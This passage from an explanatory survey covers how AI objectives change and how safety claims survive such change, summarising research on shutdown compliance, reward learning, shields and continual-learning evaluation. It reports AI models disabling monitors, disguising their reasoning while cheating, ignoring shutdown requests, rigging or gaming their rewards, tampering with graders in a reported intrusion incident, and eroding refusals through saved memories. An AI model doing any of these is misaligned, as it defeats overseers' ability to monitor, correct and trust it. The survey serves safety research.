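Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervision. At the highest density, they picked 0.33 supervised fruits per run, compared with 7.82 under standard training, and a third fewer ripe fruits. Where fruit was plentiful, a large reward for updating worked almost as well as the transformation, but it worked less well where fruit was scarce.

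### From gridworlds to language models

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using prompts alone. The models had to cheat on 64 programming tasks while a monitor read their reasoning. When the prompt also offered a command to disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 used it on 87.5% of tasks, GLM-5-Turbo on all of them and GPT-OSS-120B on 32.8%. When another prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it, the rates fell to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5 and zero for the others.

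That fall mostly shows that the models followed an instruction. More interestingly, Kimi-K2.5 stopped disguising its reasoning. When it could disable the monitor, it had disguised its reasoning in 46.6% of its cheating attempts. The other two models had rarely disguised theirs, so this evidence comes mainly from one model. The test left out the learned value predictions and the bonus, which are the parts of the proposal most in doubt.

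Language models also have to recognise an update request, whereas the gridworlds give the agent a signal. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and gave seven current models a tool to check the sender's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, 11.7% on a set of terminal tasks. In a smaller test without the signature tool, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%.

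Models that obeyed genuine requests more readily were often easier to fool. When Biyani and colleagues hid a shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. A designated channel is therefore useful only if the model can tell it apart from other text.

In most failures on the two benchmarks, the models kept working and didn't choose the explicit option to refuse or postpone. Hudson's design requires refusal to be a separate, recorded choice, so the surrounding software would have to enforce an accepted shutdown without relying on the model to stop. The seven models had not been trained on transformed rewards for the study, so its results don't show whether such training would work.

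### Balancing terms and indifference to running time

Holtman's balancing term requires an estimate of what the agent could achieve under both the old and new objectives. Hudson's score requires only a prediction for the old objective, so the agent can learn it without knowing the next objective. However, Hudson's agent needs a working refusal option, which Holtman's agent does not need.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, instead train agents to have no preference over how long they run. The agents play coin games like Cullen and colleagues', where a button delays the end. The reward for each coin includes the factor

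λ^(N − (i−1)/k),

where λ is between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible run lengths, and N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run four times in a row would have its next reward multiplied by 0.81 for another long run and by about 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't tell the runs apart, so its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random and collect as much as it can in each.

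Thornley and colleagues found that this training took only slightly longer than ordinary training, and concluded that the downside of making agents shutdownable might be small. Thorstad measures the downside in lost coins and points out that it has no upper limit, because the agent still chooses the short run half the time, however many coins a longer one would bring. Thornley and colleagues accept this in the grid world, because an agent that preferred longer runs might resist shutdown. They argue that in deployment, where run lengths are uncertain, the agent would simply never give anything up to make a longer run more likely.

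Hudson objects that such an agent plans for each possible length as if that length were certain, and so gives too much weight to a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command. The method also addresses only when the agent stops, so developers who wanted to replace its objective and keep it running would have to make it treat the replacement as a shutdown.

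## Agents that learn their objective while pursuing it

Holtman's and Hudson's agents receive each new objective from people who have already decided what it should be. An agent can instead infer its objective from experience, for example by asking people what they want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, within a single life. Developers usually separate these stages. When the stages overlap, the agent's actions affect what it learns, so it may try to learn an objective that is easy to satisfy.

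### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose a translation agent has to ask a supervisor how to score a batch of documents before delivering it. One supervisor will say to count every page, which gives the batch a score of 10. Another will say to count only the pages that readers find useful, which gives it a score of 2. The agent adopts the first answer it hears. If it knows in advance what each supervisor will say, it asks the one who counts every page, because that gives the higher score. It learns nothing about what the company wants, because it has in effect chosen its own objective.

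Now suppose that asking the first supervisor delays the batch, and that both objectives deduct 3 for the delay.

| Action | Score if every page counts | Score if only useful pages count | Score by the objective it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the first supervisor | 7 | −1 | 7 |
| Ask the second supervisor | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The agent still asks the first supervisor because 7 is more than 2, even though asking the second would have been better by 3 points under either objective. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty". In their version, a child asks a parent which career to pursue, and the two careers are worth 10 and 1.

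The agent may also avoid learning its objective. Suppose both supervisors would tell it to count only useful pages. The agent can predict this answer, but its learning rule responds only to answers it has heard, so it gives the two objectives equal weight until then. Asking is worth 2 and not asking is worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so it never asks.

Uncertainty about the answers weakens the incentive to steer but doesn't necessarily remove it. Let p be the probability that the first supervisor says to count every page, and q the probability that the second does. Asking the first is worth 2 + 8p and asking the second 2 + 8q, so the agent would give up to 8(p − q) points to ask the first. That is 4 points when p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, and zero when p equals q.

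### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that a good learning process should meet. Let a history h be the complete record of what the agent did and observed. The learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h), and e(h) is the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history g, the sum

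Σ P(h | g, π) e(h), over all complete histories h,

is the same for every policy π. In words, nothing the agent does can change the average objective it expects to end up with.

The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule η gives each reward function a probability in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h), over all environments μ.

The right objective depends only on facts about the world, and the agent learns from experience which world it is in. A process that fails the first condition is riggable.

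With the two supervisors, the classification depends on what the agent believes about their answers.

| The agent's belief | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The supervisors agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The first will say every page and the second only useful pages | Riggable |

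In the middle case, the average objective is an even mixture whichever supervisor the agent asks. But in a world where the supervisors would disagree, the agent's choice of supervisor still determines which objective it adopts. No fixed rule η can describe this, because η would have to assign that world one objective if the agent asks the first supervisor and the other if it asks the second.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the middle case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give a worse example, in which a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally earns a reward if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps them, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance of being rewarded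 for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent's best strategy is to swap the rewards and then lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

As a partial converse, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average objective after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. For the middle case, the counterpart makes the batch worth 14 if both supervisors would say "every page", −2 if both would say "useful pages", and 6 if they would disagree. After the agent asks one supervisor and hears "every page", it considers 14 and 6 equally likely, so the average is 10, as before.

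Nobody asked for an objective that makes the batch worth 14. The counterpart also preserves the agent's best behaviour, so some uninfluenceable version of the chess agent must lose on purpose. Uninfluenceability therefore prevents an agent from steering what it learns, but it doesn't ensure that the rule connecting facts to objectives is sensible.

An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. For every riggable process, replacing the candidate objectives with some other set would lead the agent to do so. An agent that behaves well under a riggable process may therefore do so only because of the particular candidates it was given.

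### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose developers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write on a sheet of paper in an hour. This process is riggable because the agent can write the reward function itself. If the developers instead specify the reward function that someone would have written if the agent had stayed off, the agent gains nothing by writing on the paper. More generally, developers choose a default policy and define the correct objective as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy.

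They tested this in a small grid world based on the career example. The agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The father was nearer than the mother. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer defined the correct objective.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own score | Ordinary agent, by the correct objective | Agent with the default policy |
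|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but both agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer, and learned the wrong objective whenever the parents disagreed.

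The experiment shows clearly how each fault arises, but its design favours the proposed solution because the default policy also defined the correct answer. Somebody in a company would have to decide in advance which supervisor counts. A default in which the agent never runs would also exclude anything people learn by watching it, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which complaints exposed after live training on user feedback.

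Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. For uploaded objectives, Holtman's balancing term removes much of the agent's incentive to interfere. Uninfluenceable learning requires people to decide in advance what counts as evidence about the objective.

### Planning with an unfinished utility function

An agent that is still refining its utility function also needs a way to judge plans that would change that function. In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain consider a plan that leads to an outcome O, in which U₂ has replaced the agent's present function, U₁. An agent that judges the plan by U₁(O) is what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, and it will resist refinement. An agent that judges the plan by U₂(O) is a hedonistic agent, and it will favour whatever function is easiest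 to satisfy.

Instead of using either, they suggest that developers define a process that produces a sequence of utility functions U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each meant to improve on the last. The agent would maximise the limit of the sequence, U∞. In their example, simulated human minds spend years working out what people value, then pass their best guess and their notes to the next group. The agent would only have to estimate where this process would end up, not run it.

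Suppose the agent thinks two versions of U∞ are equally likely. One action scores 10 under the first version and −10 under the second, another does the reverse, and a cautious action scores 3 under both. If finding out which version is correct would lower its score by 1, the agent investigates first, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 from doing so. If investigating would instead do harm that lowers the score by 8 under both versions, it expects only 2 and takes the cautious action. The agent therefore has a reason to learn about its objective, but not by whatever means are available. It would also resist attempts to give it an objective other than U∞.

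These incentives depend on U∞ being outside the agent's control. Skalse and Shovelain acknowledge that the process might need new information about people, perhaps from a survey, and that the agent could then influence the result. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the learning could become riggable again. The design also requires the process to have a well-defined limit that matches what people value. One commenter objected that this hides the hardest part of the problem inside the process. The objection is fair, though the proposal makes clear what the process would have to achieve.

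### People who change their minds

An agent might also influence its objective by changing what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that many alignment methods assume a single objective whose authority stays the same over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's reward function can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does.

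In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. The first time the agent shows him one, he scores the experience at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If the agent adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive by the third theory. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences, where the first can change into the second but not back. If the agent can earn a higher average score after the change than before it, causing the change is worthwhile over a long enough planning horizon.

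Using the person's initial preferences throughout would make the objective uninfluenceable, because the agent can't alter what those preferences were. But the agent could still change the person. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An agent that serves his initial ambition persuades him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him, even though he scores each step at −10 once he is one. The same kind of agent would try to keep Bob a believer if he were one at the start.

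Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. For example, one lets an agent act only when every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI, which leaves it nothing to do in Bob's case. Making the learning process uninfluenceable is therefore not enough to protect people from influence.

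### The price of fixing an objective in advance

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that specifying an objective once and leaving it alone becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable, though developers might prefer this to avoid the problems of learning during use. In their model, a designer supplies a proxy for the true reward function before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

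They make two strong assumptions about the true rewards. Knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about whether any other is good, and which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to which are good. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V. The threshold lies between what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective and what it would achieve by acting with no information at all. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

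D(V, v) / a

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the average result of maximising the best arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D(V, v) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability v. The quantity a is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over environments.

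With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, about as much as a small photograph. Designers could easily supply that. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be far larger. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe future might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions in case most proved unattainable. These are rough guesses that don't follow from the theorem. The theorem shows how the requirement grows, but the conclusion that a safe objective is out of reach depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare or hard to bring about.

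Limiting the agent's optimisation can help. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour. This holds whenever the best uninformed policies would differ in how well they actually perform. But the penalty also limits how much good the agent can do.

They also suggest updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could comment on what the agent does, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn about the designer's preferences from the environment. In the simplest case in their paper, outcomes fall into 1/a groups, only one of which is attainable, and the designer has to identify safe outcomes in all of them. An agent that had already found the attainable group could ask about that group alone, which would reduce the minimum in the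 example from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits.

This saving supports learning during use, but the 2020 conditions still matter. An agent that asks questions can choose which outcomes to mention and how to describe them, which may make the learning riggable. Meeting both conditions is also not enough to prevent catastrophe, since a proxy that never changes is trivially uninfluenceable and can still lead to one. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

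In a later paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, changed the definition of catastrophe. The upper reference point is now the value of deploying no agent, and the lower one is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if it is no better than

η × (lower value) + (1 − η) × (upper value).

In the grid example, the two values are 0 and about 7.8, so a result of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The new upper point is more useful to a developer, who has to decide whether deploying an agent is better than not deploying it.

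### Learned trade-offs and how training can undo them

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that agents should keep learning from people after deployment, because the trade-offs people make change. They consider an agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each round, many copies of the agent face the same situation. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce.

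If people reward the task 80% of the time and obeying the rule the other 20%, a copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of a reward. But if every copy does so, the population dies out the first time people reward obeying the rule. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% obey the rule. This result requires that the copies share the same risk, that unrewarded copies leave no successors, and that the population is very large.

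An agent can learn these proportions by counting. After n encounters with a situation, k of which rewarded the task, it chooses the task with probability

(α + k) / (α + β + n),

where α and β express its initial leaning. If people's reward frequencies stay the same, this probability converges to the frequency with which they reward the task. A policy with fixed weights can go wrong even where people never reward the task, because a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. In a simulation with 144 situations, the best fixed weights lost 0.074 units of growth per round compared with the ideal policy, and the learned policy lost 0.005 after 20,000 rounds.

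Later training can reverse what the agent has learned. Suppose people have rewarded good conduct every time in some situation, and developers then put the agent in a test environment that rewards only task completion. With α = β = 1, Brennan and colleagues obtain these results:

| Earlier encounters with people | Test encounters before the agent breaks the rule at least half the time | Test encounters by which a first violation is more likely than not |
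|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Reversing the agent's usual behaviour takes as many test encounters as it previously had with people. The first violation comes much sooner, because the number of test encounters before it grows only with the square root of the number of earlier encounters. If 100 copies acted at once, the first violation would come after 4 test encounters instead of 37. An agent that forgets is even more vulnerable. If each new encounter moves its behaviour 10% of the way towards the latest reward, 7 test encounters reverse it, however much it had learned from people.

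Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. One that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 test encounters per situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters per situation. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend that later environments also reward good conduct, or that developers prevent test environments from changing the policy. They also recommend absolute prohibitions where developers are certain that people will never reward an action. Later training can't remove such a prohibition, even if the developers were wrong.

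In the model, the agent's actions don't affect which action the environment rewards. This resembles uninfluenceable learning, since how often people reward each action is a fact the agent discovers by counting. The comparison fits less well once there is a test environment, because what the agent learns then depends on where its developers send it. If an agent that plans ahead could choose its next environment, it might prefer the test environment for the same reason that the translation agent prefers the first supervisor. An agent that uses the counting rule has no such preference, because it doesn't plan ahead.

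Brennan and colleagues begin with an incident in which agents did try to influence their rewards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such manipulation. Agents like these might use further contact with human evaluators to learn how to influence them, and the model does not guarantee that their conduct would improve.

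## Testing and proving safety when the objective can change

After any of the changes described so far, someone has to decide which earlier safety results still apply. A released model has benchmark scores, reports of attempts to make it misbehave, and perhaps an outside approval, all of which refer to one exact set of parameters. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of letting a model learn in use is the loss of this certification, rather than the computing time. Few developers can repeat every test after every change, so they need to know which results depended on the old objective.

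### Which safety claims survive

A safety claim can be about what a system can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities), or a limit that holds whatever objective it pursues. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) observes that the same traffic model suggests different routes depending on whether the software minimises travel time or fuel.

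For example, a delivery company's route planner might give each route a cost of

minutes + w × litres of fuel

and pick the cheapest. The main road takes 30 minutes and 4 litres, and a lane past a school takes 33 minutes and 3 litres. With w = 1, the costs are 34 and 36, so lorries take the main road. Testers run 10,000 trips, see no lorry near the school, and report that the planner keeps lorries away from children. Then fuel prices rise and the company sets w to 4. The costs become 46 and 45, and every lorry goes past the school.

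As with the recommender's weights, neither the code nor the formula has changed. A proof that the planner always returns the route the formula ranks best would still be valid, but it would not show which route that is. The testers had found a tendency that lasts only while w is below 3. A claim about capability, such as that the planner can find a route to any address within a second, would still be true after the edit. A limit on the available routes would also still hold. If the company had left the lane off the lorries' map, the planner could not send them there at any value of w.

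Claims about what a model can do are less likely to hold after developers retrain it, because retraining can add abilities as well as remove them. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a finding that adding computer code to a model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. New tools can also add abilities. For example, a model that couldn't move money can do so once someone connects it to a bank account. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continual training of a large model, recommends using a broad range of tests to measure what has changed since the starting version. Tests of the new task alone may miss skills the model has lost.

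### Building a shield

The safety claims that best survive a change of objective are about limits enforced outside the learned policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a separate checker, called a shield, that lets an agent take only actions that satisfy a formal safety rule.

The example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent learns when to open and close the valve to save energy.

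Engineers first write the safety rule, such as "the level in the tank always stays below 100", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They also write a rough model of every way the level could change from one second to the next. A program combines the rule and the model into a game in which the agent sets the valve and the environment chooses the flows. The game for this tank has 602 states.

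The program then works backwards from the states that break the rule. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can force the tank into a state that breaks the rule or one already marked dangerous. It repeats this until it finds no more dangerous states. The remaining states form the "winning region", and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the tank inside it.

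The result agrees with simple arithmetic. Opening the valve at 93 litres can add 6 litres before the valve may close, bringing the level to 99. Opening it at 94 could bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening above 93. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres before it may open again, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can check the agent's choices and replace any that are unsafe. Replacement works even with a policy that can't be retrained. However, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them, so engineers have to leave the shield on after training.

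### Why the guarantee holds for any reward

The reward plays no part in building the shield. From every state in the winning region, at least one action keeps the tank in the region whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only such actions. If the tank starts in the region, it is therefore still there after each one-second step, whichever permitted actions the agent chooses. The agent's developers could tell it to save energy, keep the tank as full as possible or even spill as much water as it can, and the tank would not overflow.

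A good score under a new objective is poor evidence of safety. In an experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

The guarantee is weaker when the shield allows some risk, which it often must. A delivery drone's shield, for example, can't rule out every collision if other aircraft behave erratically. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that permit an action if the agent could still keep the chance of a breach within a limit afterwards. In one example, the limit is 10% over four steps, action A is safe, and action B causes a breach 10% of the time. The shield permits B at every step, because the agent could always choose A from then on.

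An agent that chooses B all four times has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of a breach. If the old objective gave it no reason to choose B, its risk was zero. A new objective that rewards B would raise it to 34% with the same shield in place. Developers who use this kind of shield therefore need to remeasure the risk whenever they change the objective.

### The model and the rule

Even a strict shield protects only against what its model includes. If someone fits a pump that delivers 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, which could bring the level to 102. A change of objective can expose an old error like this. An agent that used to keep the tank half full would never have tested the shield near 93 litres, but one told to keep the tank as full as possible would do so all the time.

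*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the need for an exact model. It learns a range for each probability from data and plans for the worst case within that range. The shield is safe with high confidence, though not with certainty, and the agent can get more reward as the data increase.

Someone also has to state the rule in terms the shield can observe. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of any state labelled "collision" but can't make its camera recognise an obstacle. Current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but a general-purpose assistant faces far more. Nobody has a formal definition of flattery or bad advice, either. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that shielding does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models.

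Developers of language models use guardrails, such as filters that block certain requests and answers. In June 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every prompt from an attacker who adapts to it. Guardrails can still stop most attacks, but developers have to keep monitoring and updating them even if the model's objective stays the same.

### When users choose the task

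Srivastava and Fainekos argue in *Safety Beyond Verification* that designers can't write all the rules for a system whose users choose its tasks. Designers can verify physical limits that should hold for every task, such as a maximum speed. But a hospital robot that never exceeds its speed limit may still take critical medicine to the wrong room, or fail to deliver it in an emergency. A new task can cause these failures even if the robot has learned nothing new.

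Srivastava and Fainekos also explain why inspecting the code helps less with a taskable robot than with an ordinary machine. Engineers of a conventional car can check the code that controls its brakes, but designers of a taskable robot can check only the planning or learning algorithm that later produces the controller for a particular user, task and building. Testers of the route planner at least knew the old value of w, whereas each user of a taskable robot in effect supplies a new objective.

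Product support is harder too. A local garage can diagnose a vibrating brake because cars of the same model are much alike, but two robots that have adapted to different hospitals may differ a lot. Verifying one of them would take a lot of work and might reveal little about the other.

Srivastava and Fainekos therefore want users to be able to assess their own systems. Software would help a user state the safety rules for a task and would query the system to find out what it can do. After an update, the software would re-examine only what might have changed. Early work suggests that this is more efficient than repeating the whole assessment, though the methods are not yet practical for most real systems.

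The argument is convincing for tasks that nobody foresaw, but designers may be able to do more in advance than it implies. A hospital could require the robot to release medicine only after it scans a matching wristband, and a shield could enforce that rule for every delivery. The emergency is harder because a shield only blocks actions. It can stop the robot from draining its battery on the way, but it can't by itself make the robot arrive.

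### Three levels of continual learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues address general-purpose systems that change automatically as people use them. They distinguish three levels by where the system keeps what it learns:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | No change |
| CL1, in-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends |
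| CL2, storage-based | Memory or files outside the model | Across sessions |
| CL3, parameter-based | The model's parameters or the agent's architecture | Across sessions |

A system can combine several levels, and many products already use the first two. The scheme leaves out one-off fine-tuning and new releases because a person decides to make those changes and can choose to test them.

An agent can become much less safe at the second level even though its parameters don't change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on a large Qwen coding model work through ordinary software problems three times and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases it neither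 refused nor did what the attacker wanted, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

Shao and colleagues also tested the third level by having two small models train themselves for 200 steps and checking them for safety every ten. Their safety declined gradually, which is somewhat encouraging because regular tests can catch a gradual decline before it goes far.

### Evaluating trajectories

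Nobody can retest every user's copy after every change, so Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study trajectories, meaning how a system's capabilities and propensities change as it gains experience. Evaluators would try to learn which behaviours a system could develop and where a particular copy is heading.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no outside harm. They could write the inputs in advance, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. They would periodically switch off learning and test the system.

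If evaluators run 300 copies through a simulated month and none develops a serious fault, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Among a million users, each with their own copy, that could still mean up to 10,000 faulty copies. The estimate is also valid only if the simulated users resemble the real ones. Ordinary simulated users don't behave like attackers, so evaluators also need runs in which someone deliberately tries to cause a fault.

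After release, a second program would use the data from the sandbox to forecast how each copy will change. It might estimate the chance that a copy's refusal rate will fall below 95% within ten sessions and alert the developers while they can still intervene. It should also report when its forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example in which a statistical model predicted how a language model's behaviour would shift as evidence accumulated within a single session.

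### Chaos and hidden attractors

Forecasting works only if small differences between copies stay fairly small. In a chaotic system, they grow exponentially. If a difference of 0.001 doubles every session and a forecast becomes useless once the difference reaches 0.1, the forecast lasts about 6.6 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend it by only 3.3 sessions. Weather forecasters face the same problem, even though they understand the physics well.

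A system may also have several attractors, states it tends to stay in once it reaches them, and its history determines which one it reaches. Even if every sandbox run ends in a harmless attractor, there may still be a dangerous one that only a rare sequence of inputs would reach. User feedback can make an attractor harder to leave, for example when users keep rewarding the behaviour typical of it.

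Chaos and new attractors are easier to detect than to rule out. Two copies that start almost alike and quickly diverge would strongly suggest chaos, and a single run can reveal a new attractor. But no number of successful runs can prove that neither problem exists elsewhere.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose designs that are easier to forecast. Developers could use update rules that shrink the differences between copies, stop a copy from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, or pause and undo learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These choices have drawbacks. For example, an update rule that makes copies more alike also erases some of what each has learned from its early experience, which may be what its user values most.

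They also reply to several objections. One is that no general-purpose system that keeps learning can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They answer that only experiments can settle this, which is fair but leaves developers without a method if the objection is correct. Another is that filtering a system's outputs is enough. They reply that filters may miss newly acquired abilities or catch them too late, though they would keep filters for stable categories such as toxic language. A third is that traditional research on online learning already has suitable tests. Those tests suit a system that learns a few well-defined tasks but become unworkable when each user's copy learns different tasks.

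This is still a proposal, and no one has shown that sandbox forecasts hold for real users over months. The sandbox is the more immediately useful part because developers could apply it to the memory features they already offer.

### Drift limits and tests that become training data

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes simpler controls that do not require a forecast. Developers would limit how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and crossing that limit would automatically trigger a new test. They would also log what the model learns and separate the components responsible for its safety behaviour from those that keep learning.

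The initiative illustrates the need with an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that objections are usually justified and refuses fewer and fewer requests, though nobody has attacked it.

If the assistant learns from test conversations, testing it more often may teach it to pass tests rather than make it safer. Switching off learning during a test, as in the sandbox proposal, prevents this, and evaluators could also test a copy and then delete it. But the assistant might still learn from ordinary use to recognise questions that look like tests. Developers who keep only the updates that pass would also be selecting for good test results, even if the assistant never learned from a test directly.

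A drift limit also needs something to measure. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. D is the share of requests for which two successive versions choose differently. Suppose an update makes a model answer 10 out of 1,000 requests that it used to decline, and decline 10 that it used to answer. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 2% and identifies the 20 requests that someone should read. D can't detect a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, because both count as answering. For a drift limit, as for Composer's frequent updates, developers should also compare each version with a fixed one, here the version that evaluators approved.

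Chance variation complicates any such limit. If a model misbehaves on 5% of prompts and each test uses 100 of them, two tests of an unchanged model will often differ by 2 or 3 percentage points. A limit of 2 points would trigger many false alarms. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore starts by comparing a model with itself to measure this variation. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice to see how large a change had to be for the method to detect it. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. As in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, a single overall score would have missed the change.

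One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who turned reasoning off to save money could therefore expose a fault that earlier tests had missed. Kaplan tested only two small models, but checking both settings takes little effort compared with the harm a missed fault could do.

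### What a verifier should record and re-check

Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers keep a "Reward Report", a document they update throughout a system's life. It records what the system optimises and why, who has a say in that choice, which events should prompt a review, and what has changed since the last review. This proposal and the cases discussed so far suggest six items for a verifier to record and recheck.

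| Item | Record | Re-check after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and weights | Every term, its weight, and what the developers measure but leave out | Which test results depended on the old values |
| Horizon | Discount factor, length of a step and expected lifetime | Behaviour at settings between the tested ones, and any new reason to resist correction |
| Feedback source | Who or what supplies the scores, how soon, and which data the developers discard | Whether the system can influence its scores |
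| Who may change them | Every person and program with access to the objective, data, memory or parameters | Whether anyone, or the system itself, has used that access without permission |
| Combined effects | All changes since the last full test, in order | The complete set of changes together |
| Route back | Saved copies of the parameters, memory, objective and training data | Whether restoring them restores the old test results |

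For the terms and weights, it helps to record how close the system is to switching behaviour, as the route planner does at w = 3. Gilbert and colleagues also ask developers to list the measures they watch but do not reward, and to explain why. Cursor used such a measure to discover that Composer was asking too many questions.

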